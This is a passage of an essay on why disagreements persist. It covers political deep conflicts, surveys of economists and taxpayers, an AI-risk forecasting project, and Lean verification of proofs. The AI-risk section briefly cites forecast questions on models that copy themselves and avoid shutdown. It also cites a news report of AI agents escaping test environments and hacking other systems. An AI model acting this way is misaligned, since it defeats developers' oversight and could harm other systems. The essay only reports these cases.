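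Almagro imagines two philosophers, Royd and Amine, who disagree about whether Wittgenstein's later work broke with his earlier work. They also disagree about what would count as a break, so their disagreement is deep. They could still have a useful conversation, and each might learn something. But Royd belongs to the department's "continental" camp and Amine to its "analytic" one, and each accuses the other's camp of trying to drive them out. Before long they are arguing about research funding and insulting each other.

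A deep conflict can arise without a clash of standards. In an example Almagro takes from the journalist Amanda Ripley, a divorcing wife asks for $4,000 a month and her husband shouts that it is absurd. They disagree about the money, but each also sees the other as an enemy who wants to make them suffer. Two feuding families could argue just as bitterly about how to cook a stew.

Almagro argues that most of today's political discussions are fruitless because they are deep conflicts, not because they are deep disagreements. Elsewhere Almagro makes the claim only about "many" or "some" political disagreements, which is as much as the argument can support. Almagro presents no new data, and the examples show that hostility can ruin a discussion but not how often it does.

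Almagro's claim also risks being true by definition. Almagro describes the deep story as what prevents people from thinking a question through together. If a dispute counts as a deep conflict only when people can't do this, every deep conflict will be fruitless. A fair test would measure hostility separately and compare friendly pairs who have different standards with hostile pairs who share them. If Almagro is right, the hostile pairs should get stuck more often.

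Almagro argues that people in polarised countries often endorse their side's deep story only in the abstract, while their judgments about particular cases don't fit it. This answers the objection that a deep story is just part of a person's worldview, which would make a deep conflict one kind of deep disagreement. The answer is plausible for some people. When it is true, working out the other side's principles won't help much, because those principles don't guide their judgments, and it would be better to begin by reducing the hostility.

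### Disputes that loyalty and intuition explain, and some they don't

The psychological view explains better than its rivals why someone whose premise has just failed so often produces another and keeps the same conclusion. We would expect a person who had reasoned from the first premise to lose some confidence. The view also helps explain why opinions about guns and the climate go together, although the two questions have little to do with each other. Different priors could describe that pattern, but they wouldn't explain why people's priors on such different subjects line up with their party. Hinges and fundamental principles also don't explain why Americans divide over the climate but not over antibiotics, since the same scientific methods apply to both.

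This view explains less about people who disagree calmly and have nothing to gain from either answer. The eighteenth-century chemists who weighed the same criteria differently were not all defending a party, and neither are the people who read about Sen's three children and give the flute to different ones. Kahan and colleagues accept that citizens who agree on the facts will still have to make value judgments about what to do, and will make them differently.

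Haidt could answer that such people are still following intuitions, for example that need matters more than ownership. That may well be true, but an intuition they state openly and keep after considering the objections is one of their premises. Someone who starts from a different intuition can be just as careful, and learning where both intuitions came from wouldn't settle who should get the flute.

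## Whether policy disputes follow values or beliefs about facts

Stevenson's distinction between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude does not settle which causes most political disputes. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, an essay first published in 1953, the economist Milton Friedman (1966) guessed that when people with no personal stake disagree about economic policy, it is usually because they predict different consequences, and less often because their basic values differ.

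Friedman's example was the minimum wage. Both sides want everyone to earn a living wage. Supporters predict that a legal minimum will reduce poverty by raising pay, while opponents predict that it will increase poverty by putting people out of work. Friedman expected that if they agreed about these effects, they would come much closer to agreeing about the law, though they might still differ over its social or political consequences.

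If he was right, research should reduce such disputes, whereas he described differences in basic values as differences "about which men can ultimately only fight". He didn't expect quick results, because economists can rarely run controlled experiments and people keep reviving failed theories. He also pointed out that his guess was itself a factual claim, which evidence could support or undermine.

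### A test on economists

Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, tested the idea on people who know the research. In summer 1996 they sent questionnaires to specialists at the US universities with the 40 leading economics departments. They received replies from 65 labour economists (39% of those they asked) and 69 public economists (66%), who study taxes and government spending.

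The two questionnaires contained 13 policy proposals, such as raising the minimum wage or adding 25 cents a gallon to the gasoline tax. The economists marked their view of each on a line from "strongly oppose" to "strongly favor", which Fuchs and colleagues scored from 0 to 100. They also estimated economic quantities, and for many of these they gave a range that they were 95% sure contained the true figure. Finally, they answered four questions about values:

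- whether the federal government should redistribute income more or less than it does now
- the same question, on the assumption that redistribution would not distort the economy
- whether policy should give more weight to equity or to efficiency
- whether it should give more weight to individual or to social responsibility

The economists disagreed widely about policy. For the typical proposal, the standard deviation of answers was 28.5 points among labour economists and 29.3 among public economists, close to the 28.9 expected if answers were spread evenly across the whole scale. The gasoline tax was the only proposal on which at least three quarters of the economists took the same side.

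The labour and public economists disagreed about facts too, and were too sure of their estimates. The median labour economist thought that a 10% rise in the minimum wage would reduce teenage employment by 1%, but the middle half of the answers ran from no effect to a 3% fall. The economists also gave ranges for their estimates. On the typical question, 41% of the labour economists' ranges and 34% of the public economists' did not include the average estimate.

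So there was plenty of factual disagreement that could have explained the disagreement about policy. The table shows the typical strength of the correlations, ignoring whether they were positive or negative.

| Correlation between | Labour economists | Public economists |
|---|---|---|
| Values and policy views | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Estimates and policy views | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Estimates and policy views, where theory connects them | 0.19 | 0.15 |
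| Values and estimates | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Many of the estimates are unrelated to many of the policies, so a low figure in the second row is expected. The third row is stronger evidence against Friedman's view because it includes only pairs that should be related, such as estimates of job losses from the minimum wage and support for raising it.

Fuchs and colleagues then combined the four values answers into a single score and used regressions to see how much of the variation in policy views they could account for. These are the results for five of the proposals, in per cent:

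| Proposal | Relevant estimates only | Values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 3 | 51 | 51 |
| End a federal affirmative action programme | 20 | 28 | 36 |
| Expand tax-free retirement accounts | 18 | 19 | 31 |
| Rely more on states to fund schools | 24 | 11 | 27 |
| Replace part of a payroll tax with compulsory saving | 9 | 2 | 10 |

Economists' values mattered more than their beliefs about facts for most of the 13 proposals. State funding was an exception. Economists who thought it would raise test scores were much more likely to support it, and their values added little to the explanation. Regressions that included both values and factual beliefs explained, on average, only 38% of the variation in policy views among labour economists and 27% among public economists.

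The minimum wage, Friedman's own example, fits his view worst. But Fuchs and colleagues asked only about teenage jobs, while the two sides Friedman described disagree about the effect on poverty. An economist who expects some teenagers to lose their jobs may still think that higher pay for everyone else will reduce poverty overall. Two economists could therefore give the same estimate for teenage jobs and still disagree about poverty. Fuchs and colleagues accept that a longer list of estimates might have explained more. They also note that economists may have read the questions differently, which would weaken the correlations with estimates.

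The answers about unions bear on Friedman's hope that research will bring agreement. The economist H. Gregg Lewis had spent many years reconciling conflicting studies of how much unions raise their members' pay. By 1996 the median estimate was 15%, and the middle half of the answers lay between 10% and 15%, a much narrower spread than for most other quantities. Yet the same economists still disagreed about whether workers should be able to form a union just by signing cards, with the middle half of the answers running from 24 to 65. Some of this disagreement may be factual, since they had not agreed on whether unions make companies more productive. They may also have differed over whether a 15% pay rise is fair redistribution or a harmful distortion.

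### Whether the values questions measure values

The most serious weakness of the study is that the values questions may be about policy. Someone who believes redistribution badly damages the economy will say the government should do less of it, however much she cares about the poor. In an earlier version of the study, *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?* (1997), Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba concede that one could also call these answers "meta" or "non-specific" policy preferences. If that is what they are, we would expect them to predict views on particular policies.

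In the published version, Fuchs and colleagues say they are not persuaded that the values answers are just sums of policy views, but find this hard to test. They point out that the values answers correlate strongly with each other, typically at 0.71, while the answers about particular policies correlate at only 0.39 for labour economists and 0.20 for public economists. This is weak evidence because three of the four values questions ask about much the same thing. A general belief that government intervention does more harm than good could also produce this pattern.

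Their two questions about redistribution give better evidence. When the economists could assume that redistribution would not distort the economy, their average support for it rose by about 12 points among labour economists and 16 among public economists. So their answers without this assumption depended partly on how much distortion they expected, as the critics suspect. But with the assumption, their answers were still about as spread out. The standard deviation rose from 23 to 26 among labour economists and fell from 21 to 19 among public economists.

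If people had disagreed about redistribution mostly because they held different beliefs about its economic costs, they should have disagreed less once everyone assumed it had none. Other beliefs may still have divided them, such as beliefs about the effects that Fuchs and colleagues say redistribution might have on crime, family stability and political harmony.

### How much economists agree

Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, found more agreement. They studied the answers to 80 questions that the University of Chicago's business school had asked a panel of distinguished economists from seven leading departments. About a quarter of the answers were "uncertain" or "no opinion", and only 6% went against the majority view. On 32 of the questions, nobody took the opposite side.

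The panel agreed most on the questions that economists had researched most. On questions with a large academic literature, the share of uncertain answers was 25 percentage points lower than on questions with none, and the share opposing the consensus was 8 points lower. The panel split most evenly over whether fracking would significantly boost US exports, a new question that had little to do with party politics.

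This is what one would expect if Friedman was right, but Gordon and Dahl compared different questions rather than following the same question as research accumulated. Some questions may attract a large literature because economists can answer them. The choice of questions also matters. Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016) complain in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession* that many were "softball" questions with textbook answers, such as whether anyone can predict the stock market.

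Gordon and Dahl found no sign of liberal and conservative camps. Van Gunten and colleagues used more answers from the same panel and a method that looks for a spectrum instead of separate groups. They found a spectrum from support for free markets to support for government intervention. It accounted for only 10–12% of the variation in answers, but that was more than in any of 1,000 trials with randomly shuffled data. Economists with ties to the Republican Party or conservative think tanks were closer to the free-market end, and so were those who worked at Chicago, Stanford or Yale.

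The two studies are compatible, since people can agree about most things and still lean in different directions on the rest. For example, the overwhelming majority of the panel agreed that President Obama's stimulus package had reduced unemployment, but the panel was more divided about whether its benefits would exceed its costs. To answer the second question, an economist has to predict more effects and decide how much each one matters.

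The spectrum doesn't show whether values or factual beliefs come first. The economists' positions on it reflected whether they thought a higher minimum wage was desirable, but also whether they thought Amazon was using its market power to reduce the supply of books, which is a factual question.

### What divides the public over taxes

Voters' reasons may differ from those of economists. Stantcheva surveyed representative samples of Americans about income tax and estate tax (a tax on what people leave when they die) in *Understanding Tax Policy*. Her questions included whether higher taxes hurt the economy, who gains from tax cuts, whether inequality is a serious problem and whether people trust the government.

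Republicans support progressive taxes less than Democrats do. Stantcheva calculated how far this gap shrinks when one compares people who give the same answers to the other questions, and then divided the reduction among those answers. For income tax, these were the main contributors:

| Answer more common among Republicans | Share of the partisan gap |
|---|---|
| I have little trust in the government | 23% |
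| Inequality is not a serious problem | 21% |
| High earners are entitled to keep their income | 21% |
| Tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone | 8% |
| Higher taxes hurt the economy | 7% |
| Unexplained | 18% |

Views about fairness and inequality explained more than half of the gap between the parties on the estate tax, while the belief that higher taxes hurt the economy explained only 4%. Stantcheva concludes that the parties differ over taxes mainly because of their ideas of fairness and their views of government, and much less because of what they think taxes do to the economy.

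This seems to count against Friedman, but that depends largely on how we classify trust in government. Someone who thinks the government will waste the money is making a prediction. If we count only the last two beliefs in the table as factual, factual beliefs explain 15% of the gap over income tax, but adding trust in government raises that to 38%. Stantcheva's measure of views on inequality also mixes facts and values, because it combines how much inequality people think there is with how much they mind it.

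She also showed randomly chosen participants short teaching videos. One explained how taxes redistribute income, another their economic costs, and a third both. The first and third increased support for progressive taxes, while the one about costs had no effect. So information about costs seems to matter less to people than information about who gains. But the redistribution video contained both facts about incomes and an argument that a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one, so we can't tell which changed people's minds.

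Democrats and Republicans give different answers to factual questions. *The Polarization of Reality* (Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva, 2020) reports that Democrats put the average tax rate on top incomes at 25% and Republicans at 31%. Americans on the left thought a child born into the poorest fifth of families had a 37% chance of still being there as an adult, while those on the right thought the chance was 30%. The correct figure was 33%, so the left guessed too high and the right too low, by about the same amount.

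Some gaps between the parties' factual beliefs are smaller than they look, because people use surveys to show support for their party. In a study quoted by the magazine Inside Story, small payments for correct answers reduced the differences between Republicans and Democrats by an average of 55–60%. More people also admitted they didn't know. Surveys without such payments may therefore overstate how much the parties' factual beliefs differ and how closely those beliefs are tied to their policies.

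### Separating facts from values

None of the correlations shows what causes what. People's values may affect which estimates they believe, and their estimates may affect what they say about values. A third influence, such as a political party, may also affect both.

Labour economists who attributed 10 percentage points more of the pay gap between men and women to discrimination were about 8 points less favourable to ending affirmative action. Among economists with the same values score, the difference was only 5.5 points.

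If economists' values shape their estimates, the smaller figure better measures the effect of those estimates, because the larger one includes some of the influence of values. But economists who think discrimination is common may have come to want more equality for that reason. In that case the larger figure is better, because the smaller one compares only people with the same values and so misses part of the estimates' effect. The survey data fit both explanations.

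An experiment can do better by giving the same facts to a random half of each side. Suppose Democrats rate a tax at 70 out of 100 and expect it to destroy 2% of jobs, while Republicans rate it at 30 and expect it to destroy 10%. The researchers show half of each party a study that estimates the loss at 5%, and check that these people now believe it. Democrats who saw the study now rate the tax at 65 and Republicans who saw it rate the tax at 40, while everyone else's ratings stay the same. The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 25, so different beliefs about jobs were responsible for 15 points of it. Values can't explain the change, because people who saw the study had the same values on average as people who didn't.

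In an experiment that Alesina and colleagues describe, researchers gave a random group of Americans pessimistic information about how rarely poor children become rich. People on both the left and the right became more pessimistic, but only those on the left became more supportive of redistribution, so the two sides moved further apart on policy. Alesina and colleagues suggest that people on the right saw the government as part of the problem and so had no reason to want it to do more.

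This shows that giving both sides the same fact doesn't necessarily reduce a policy dispute, but it doesn't measure how much of the original gap came from different beliefs about mobility. To measure that, the researchers would have had to bring the two sides' beliefs together, but they pushed both in the same direction.

Rekker, a political scientist at Radboud University, used corrective information in an experiment with 2,253 Americans on income differences, immigration, climate change and defence spending. On every issue except immigration, Democrats and Republicans were at least as divided about the current facts as about their ideals for the future, and correcting the facts reduced some of their polarisation. These results are more favourable to Friedman's view than the surveys of economists are, perhaps because ordinary citizens have more factual errors to correct.

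If people still disagree after reading the facts in an experiment, even a good experiment can't show that the remaining disagreement comes from values. People may not believe what they read, or their disagreement may depend on a fact that nobody gave them, such as how much of the money the government would waste. Researchers can test more facts, but they can't easily tell people what would happen if the policy became law, which is the fact that matters most in many policy disputes.

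Fuchs and colleagues also suggest that future surveys ask economists what new findings would change their minds about a policy. If a supporter of the minimum wage says she would oppose it if it eliminated more than 5% of teenage jobs, and an opponent says he would support it if it eliminated fewer, research could settle their dispute. If neither can think of such a finding, better estimates of job losses probably won't help.

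## Whether starting points change under argument and evidence

Fuchs and colleagues wanted to ask economists what findings would change their minds. Other researchers have watched people argue for weeks, or measured people's beliefs before and after a conversation. Many of the people they studied changed their minds about something, usually slightly, but it is much harder to tell whether anyone gave up a starting point.

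### Two months of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

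Eleven of the participants were sceptics, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction in an earlier forecasting tournament. Nine of these were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting events. The organisers expected the other eleven, the "concerned" group, to put the risk above 10%. This group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved them.

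*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which AI-risk sceptics and people concerned about the risk spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking on video calls. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

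| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and none raised theirs. But the project began just after the release of GPT-4, and three of the six said they lowered their estimates because governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI. Only one cited anything like an argument, saying they better understood how often other species died out after humans appeared. The organisers had no comparison group of people who followed the news without taking part, so we can't tell how much the discussions contributed.

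In a survey at the end, each group listed the best arguments on the other side. The lists mostly matched what the other side had said, so the two groups did not simply misunderstand each other.

### How much the cruxes could settle

The participants also looked for cruxes, mostly questions that would have an answer by 2030. They and the organisers thought of about 250, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the risk each person should assign if the answer was "no".

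The table shows each group's median risk estimate, in per cent, under both answers. "Alignment" means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

| Question | Concerned, if yes | Concerned, if no | Sceptics, if yes | Sceptics, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will evaluators find that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 25 | 23 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 6 | 32 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
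| Will the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 5% or more? | 28 | 17 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Will there be a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who have studied it accept? | 2 | 24 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Will AI solve one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics? | 20 | 24 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The first question narrowed the gap between the groups the most. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If evaluators find these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, so they would disagree more. If evaluators have not found them by the end of 2030, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%. Both thought the second outcome more likely, so they should expect their disagreement to shrink on average, but only by about one percentage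 point out of nearly 23.

Starting estimates persist partly because of arithmetic. A person who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%. So even a completely open-minded sceptic has to expect that their estimate will probably stay low.

These figures are also only people's predictions about their own reactions, which may be unreliable. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet a few lowered them substantially during the project because policymakers had begun to take an interest. Their answers also depended on how long they thought about the question. The median risk they expected to estimate after two escalating disasters caused by AI was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when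 they spent about an hour.

### Which cruxes have since been decided

The condition in the mathematics forecasting question seems to have been met. The question covered the Millennium Prize problems and the problems David Hilbert posed in 1900, and the Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis on November 20, 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Under the question's rules, a panel of experts has to judge whether the AI found the key pieces of the solution.

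In 2023, the median sceptic gave this a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 10%. Neither group expected it to change their view of the risk much, and the concerned group even expected to be slightly less worried if it happened. A striking advance in AI can therefore answer one of the questions on the list without resolving much of the dispute.

The first question in the table remains open until the end of 2030. It lists ARC Evals, now called METR, as a possible judge. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (October 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. That doesn't sound like a "yes". A "no" would bring Blake and Yael closer, but it can't come before the deadline, so they will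 have to wait four more years for it.

Another question was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it showed "power-seeking behavior", which includes hacking on its own initiative. Reuters (December 2026), citing a Bloomberg report, said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. These cases may count as power-seeking behavior, but they don't show whether the developers tried to disable or destroy the systems.

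### What kept the two groups apart

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to different expectations about the distant future. Both the concerned group and the sceptics thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They also gave fairly similar chances (40% and 30% respectively) that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within a thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450.

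The groups also seemed to have different basic outlooks. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that many separate things would have to go wrong for everyone to die. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill everyone or that people will go on living alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

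These look like good candidates for starting points, but Rosenberg and colleagues inferred them from the discussions and didn't test them. They report, for example, that the concerned group put more trust in long theoretical arguments. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the report asked whether the group trusts such arguments in general or only about AI. Another suggested that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory because they have no precedent to cite. If so, the concerned group's reliance on theory might result from their view of AI rather than cause it.

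A third reader noticed that when the sceptics summarised the other side's case, they left out the idea that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics may have understood the other side's individual arguments better than the outlook behind them.

Both groups also said they would learn a lot if people like them changed their minds. The median sceptic would raise their estimate to 1% if superforecasters became worried, but would not change it if alignment researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would treat a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence. This resembles Elga's case of Ann and Beth, in which each has doubts about the other's judgment because of their wider disagreements.

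### Scientists who test their disagreements together

The forecasters had to wait for events, but scientists with rival theories can sometimes run an experiment to decide between the theories. In an adversarial collaboration, they design the study together, ideally after agreeing on what each theory predicts. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 researchers from 13 such projects. About ten (34%) reported that beliefs had changed, about seven (24%) that they had not, and about twelve (41%) gave answers that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated.

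The survey asked, "Did either of you shift your priors", so a respondent could answer "yes" even if only their opponent had changed. Isch and colleagues sorted the answers themselves and did not measure anyone's beliefs before or after the project.

Some of the people who answered "complicated" had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. This seems to count as a change if they had previously thought their own theory held everywhere. But scientists like to think of themselves as open-minded, so some may have exaggerated how much they changed.

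No respondent said the results had favoured their opponent's theory over their own, while five complained that their opponent had not changed their mind enough. Perhaps people whose theories did badly were less willing to answer the survey, or respondents may have read mixed results in their own favour. Some people had good reason not to change their minds, because their experiments had been inconclusive.

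Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and everyone who responded came from a project that had been published or was nearly finished. Researchers who had given up on a collaboration might have answered differently. The respondents had also agreed with their opponents on how to run a test, the kind of shared method that Melchior's creationist and scientist lack. The survey is therefore better evidence of how scientists revise theories within a shared framework than of whether they revise the framework.

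### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories look like a harder case, because a believer can treat any evidence against the theory as part of the cover-up. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Those who had none described another belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. All participants rated their confidence in their belief from 0 to 100 before and after a short chat with the language model GPT-4o, whose task was to talk them out of it with facts and evidence.

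Among the 955 people in the final sample, confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs.

The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. In their final comments, 45% of the second group clearly took the "expert" for a human, while 21% suspected an AI. Neither the label nor instructing the model to write more like a human made a significant difference to how much people's confidence fell. This suggests that people were responding to what the model wrote, not to a belief that machines are impartial.

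The change was modest, though. Participants' confidence fell by ten points, about 12% of its initial level, so the average believer seems to have gone from the eighties to the seventies. Most people who are 75% sure of a conspiracy theory would still say they believe it.

Even this may overstate the effect of the conversation. Boissin and colleagues excluded anyone whose initial confidence was below 50. Some of those who remained had probably given an unusually high rating the first time, and their ratings would tend to fall the second time even without a conversation. Every participant got the debunking conversation, so the study had no untreated group in which to measure that fall. Participants also gave their second rating right after the conversation, when some may have wanted to seem reasonable. An earlier study by three of the same researchers did find a lasting reduction in conspiracy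 beliefs.

The results still count against the idea that conspiracy theories are generally immune to evidence. In Johnson's terms, a belief that weakens after a few minutes of contrary facts was probably not a hinge. But the facts could persuade only people who already accepted that kind of evidence. The experiment didn't measure whether participants came to trust scientists or governments more, or whether they would be slower to believe another conspiracy theory.

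### Changed minds online

Seeing the same evidence can also leave the public more divided. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, give the example of the 2018 US Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford and the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh both testified about her accusation against him. These are the results of polls taken before and after it:

| Whom people believed | Before | After |
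|---|---|---|
| Ford | 32% | 45% |
| Kavanaugh | 26% | 33% |
| Unsure | 42% | 22% |

After the hearing, 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. These totals don't show whether anyone changed sides. Many undecided people may have just adopted their party's view, in which case the testimony changed their opinion of the witnesses but not their party loyalty.

Freeborn and colleagues studied persuasion on Change My View, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a badge called a delta to any reply that changes their view. The data covered 3,051 posts and more than 290,000 comments. A language model labelled replies by which of ten strategies they used, and the researchers tested which strategies were associated with receiving a delta.

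Replies that conceded a point or offered a compromise were the most likely to succeed, followed by those that showed empathy. Replies that attacked the poster's assumptions or changed the subject did worse than average. Using logic and evidence was associated with slightly less success, and appeals to authority made no clear difference.

This doesn't show that evidence makes people harder to persuade. Logic and evidence was the most common strategy, so people probably used it on stubborn posters as well as persuadable ones. People may also find it easier to concede a point to a poster who is already wavering. Boissin and colleagues, who controlled what participants read, found that a model arguing from facts and evidence reduced confidence, and that a more human-like style did not strengthen the effect. But a human-like style isn't the same as making concessions, so both studies could be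 right.

A delta is also a rough measure of persuasion. Freeborn and colleagues point out that a poster who awards one may have abandoned their view, qualified it or merely accepted a good point. And the posters had asked strangers to persuade them, which most people in a heated dispute never do.

### Beliefs, values and outlooks

The clearest changes in these studies were in factual beliefs. The people who talked to GPT-4o became less sure of particular claims, and some of the scientists came to think their theories applied more narrowly. A delta might sometimes mark a change in someone's values, but it doesn't record what kind of view changed. None of these studies measured how people weighed one good against another. In the AI-risk project, the groups' outlooks seemed to stay the same, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not measure those either.

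People's conclusions don't reliably show whether their starting points have changed. A conspiracy theorist can give up one theory and still distrust every official source. An AI sceptic can come to trust theoretical arguments a little more and still think the risk is about 0.1%.

A better experiment would measure the starting point separately. For example, to test whether argument can change how people weigh equality against enterprise, researchers could first estimate each person's weights from a series of choices between policies on schools, housing and health care. They could then randomly assign people to hear arguments about why equality matters, to hear only facts about the effects of taxes, or to discuss something unrelated.

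Afterwards, everyone would give their opinion on taxes and make another set of choices about the other policies, which nobody had mentioned in the discussions. If the arguments about equality had changed how people weighed the two goods, their choices about schools and housing should change too. If only their opinion on taxes changed, they probably weighed the goods as before.

The same approach would work for testing whether outlooks change. Researchers could ask whether two months of arguing about AI had also made sceptics more willing to trust theoretical arguments about pandemics or the climate, compared with similar sceptics who had not taken part.

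To learn about people in general, the researchers would need to recruit some who don't enjoy arguing and track those who drop out. They would also need to repeat the measurements months later, preferably with choices that cost people something, such as how to divide a real donation between two charities.

If an argument changes how much a woman cares about equality, she may have cared about it for a reason that the argument refuted. In that case, her original commitment to equality was by definition not a starting point. If researchers reclassified every value that changed in this way, they could never find a starting point that changed under argument. They could avoid this by asking people beforehand which commitments they hold for no further reason, and not reclassifying those commitments later.

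## Mathematics, where proofs can be checked and axioms are still disputed

In a political argument, it is often hard to tell whether two people disagree about an inference or a starting point. These are easier to tell apart in mathematics because a computer can now check every inference in a proof. This partly fulfils Leibniz's hope of settling disputes by calculation, but mathematicians still disagree about which axioms to accept and, more recently, about what proofs are for.

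### What a proof assistant certifies

A proof assistant is a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from stated axioms and rules. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which the computer scientist Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems, and new proofs can build on any of them.

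To check a theorem in Lean, a person writes the statement and a proof in Lean's language. The program's core, called the kernel, then checks the proof step by step. If the kernel accepts the proof and has no bugs, the statement follows from the axioms. Lean cannot test whether the axioms are true.

In the proof assistant Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists the axioms that a proof relies on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second ensures that things grouped as equivalent, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, become the same object. The third is a version of the axiom of choice, which mathematicians argued about for decades.

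Users can also add their own axioms. Someone could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then prove it in one line. Lean would accept the proof, which is valid, but the `#print axioms` command would list the hypothesis among the axioms used.

A reader also has to check that the formal statement means what it should. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Someone could easily write this in Lean for all natural numbers, but Lean counts 0 as one, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that statement is false.

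People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A formal statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is harder to notice. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 AI-generated results with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. Mistakes in definitions can also go unnoticed. The Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups by the company Axiom depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those of the most exotic groups.

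### A proof settled in a day and one disputed for years

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read, but volunteers settled whether it was valid within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks, all of which Buzzard had recommended for AI-generated proofs nine days earlier.

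The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Using several checkers mattered because someone had recently found a bug in Lean that could have let a false proof through. Two of the checkers have a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

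The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who ran many of these tests, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof uses only the three usual axioms and that one independent checker finished checking it in 28 minutes. These checks did not explain the proof, and the next day Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* that nobody had yet understood it.

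The abc conjecture has had a very different history. For positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that have no common factor and satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*, it relates *c* to *d*, the product of the different primes that divide any of the three. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so *d* is 210, much larger than *c*. For 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are only 2 and 3, so *d* is 6, smaller than *c*. According to the conjecture, *c* is seldom much larger than *d*. More exactly, for any ε above zero, only finitely many such triples have *c* greater than *d* to the power 1 + ε.

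In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University announced a proof of the abc conjecture in four papers totaling about 500 pages, which relied on his own theory. Three months later, O'Neil (2012) objected in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that nobody has proved a theorem until they can readily convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them was Mochizuki's job.

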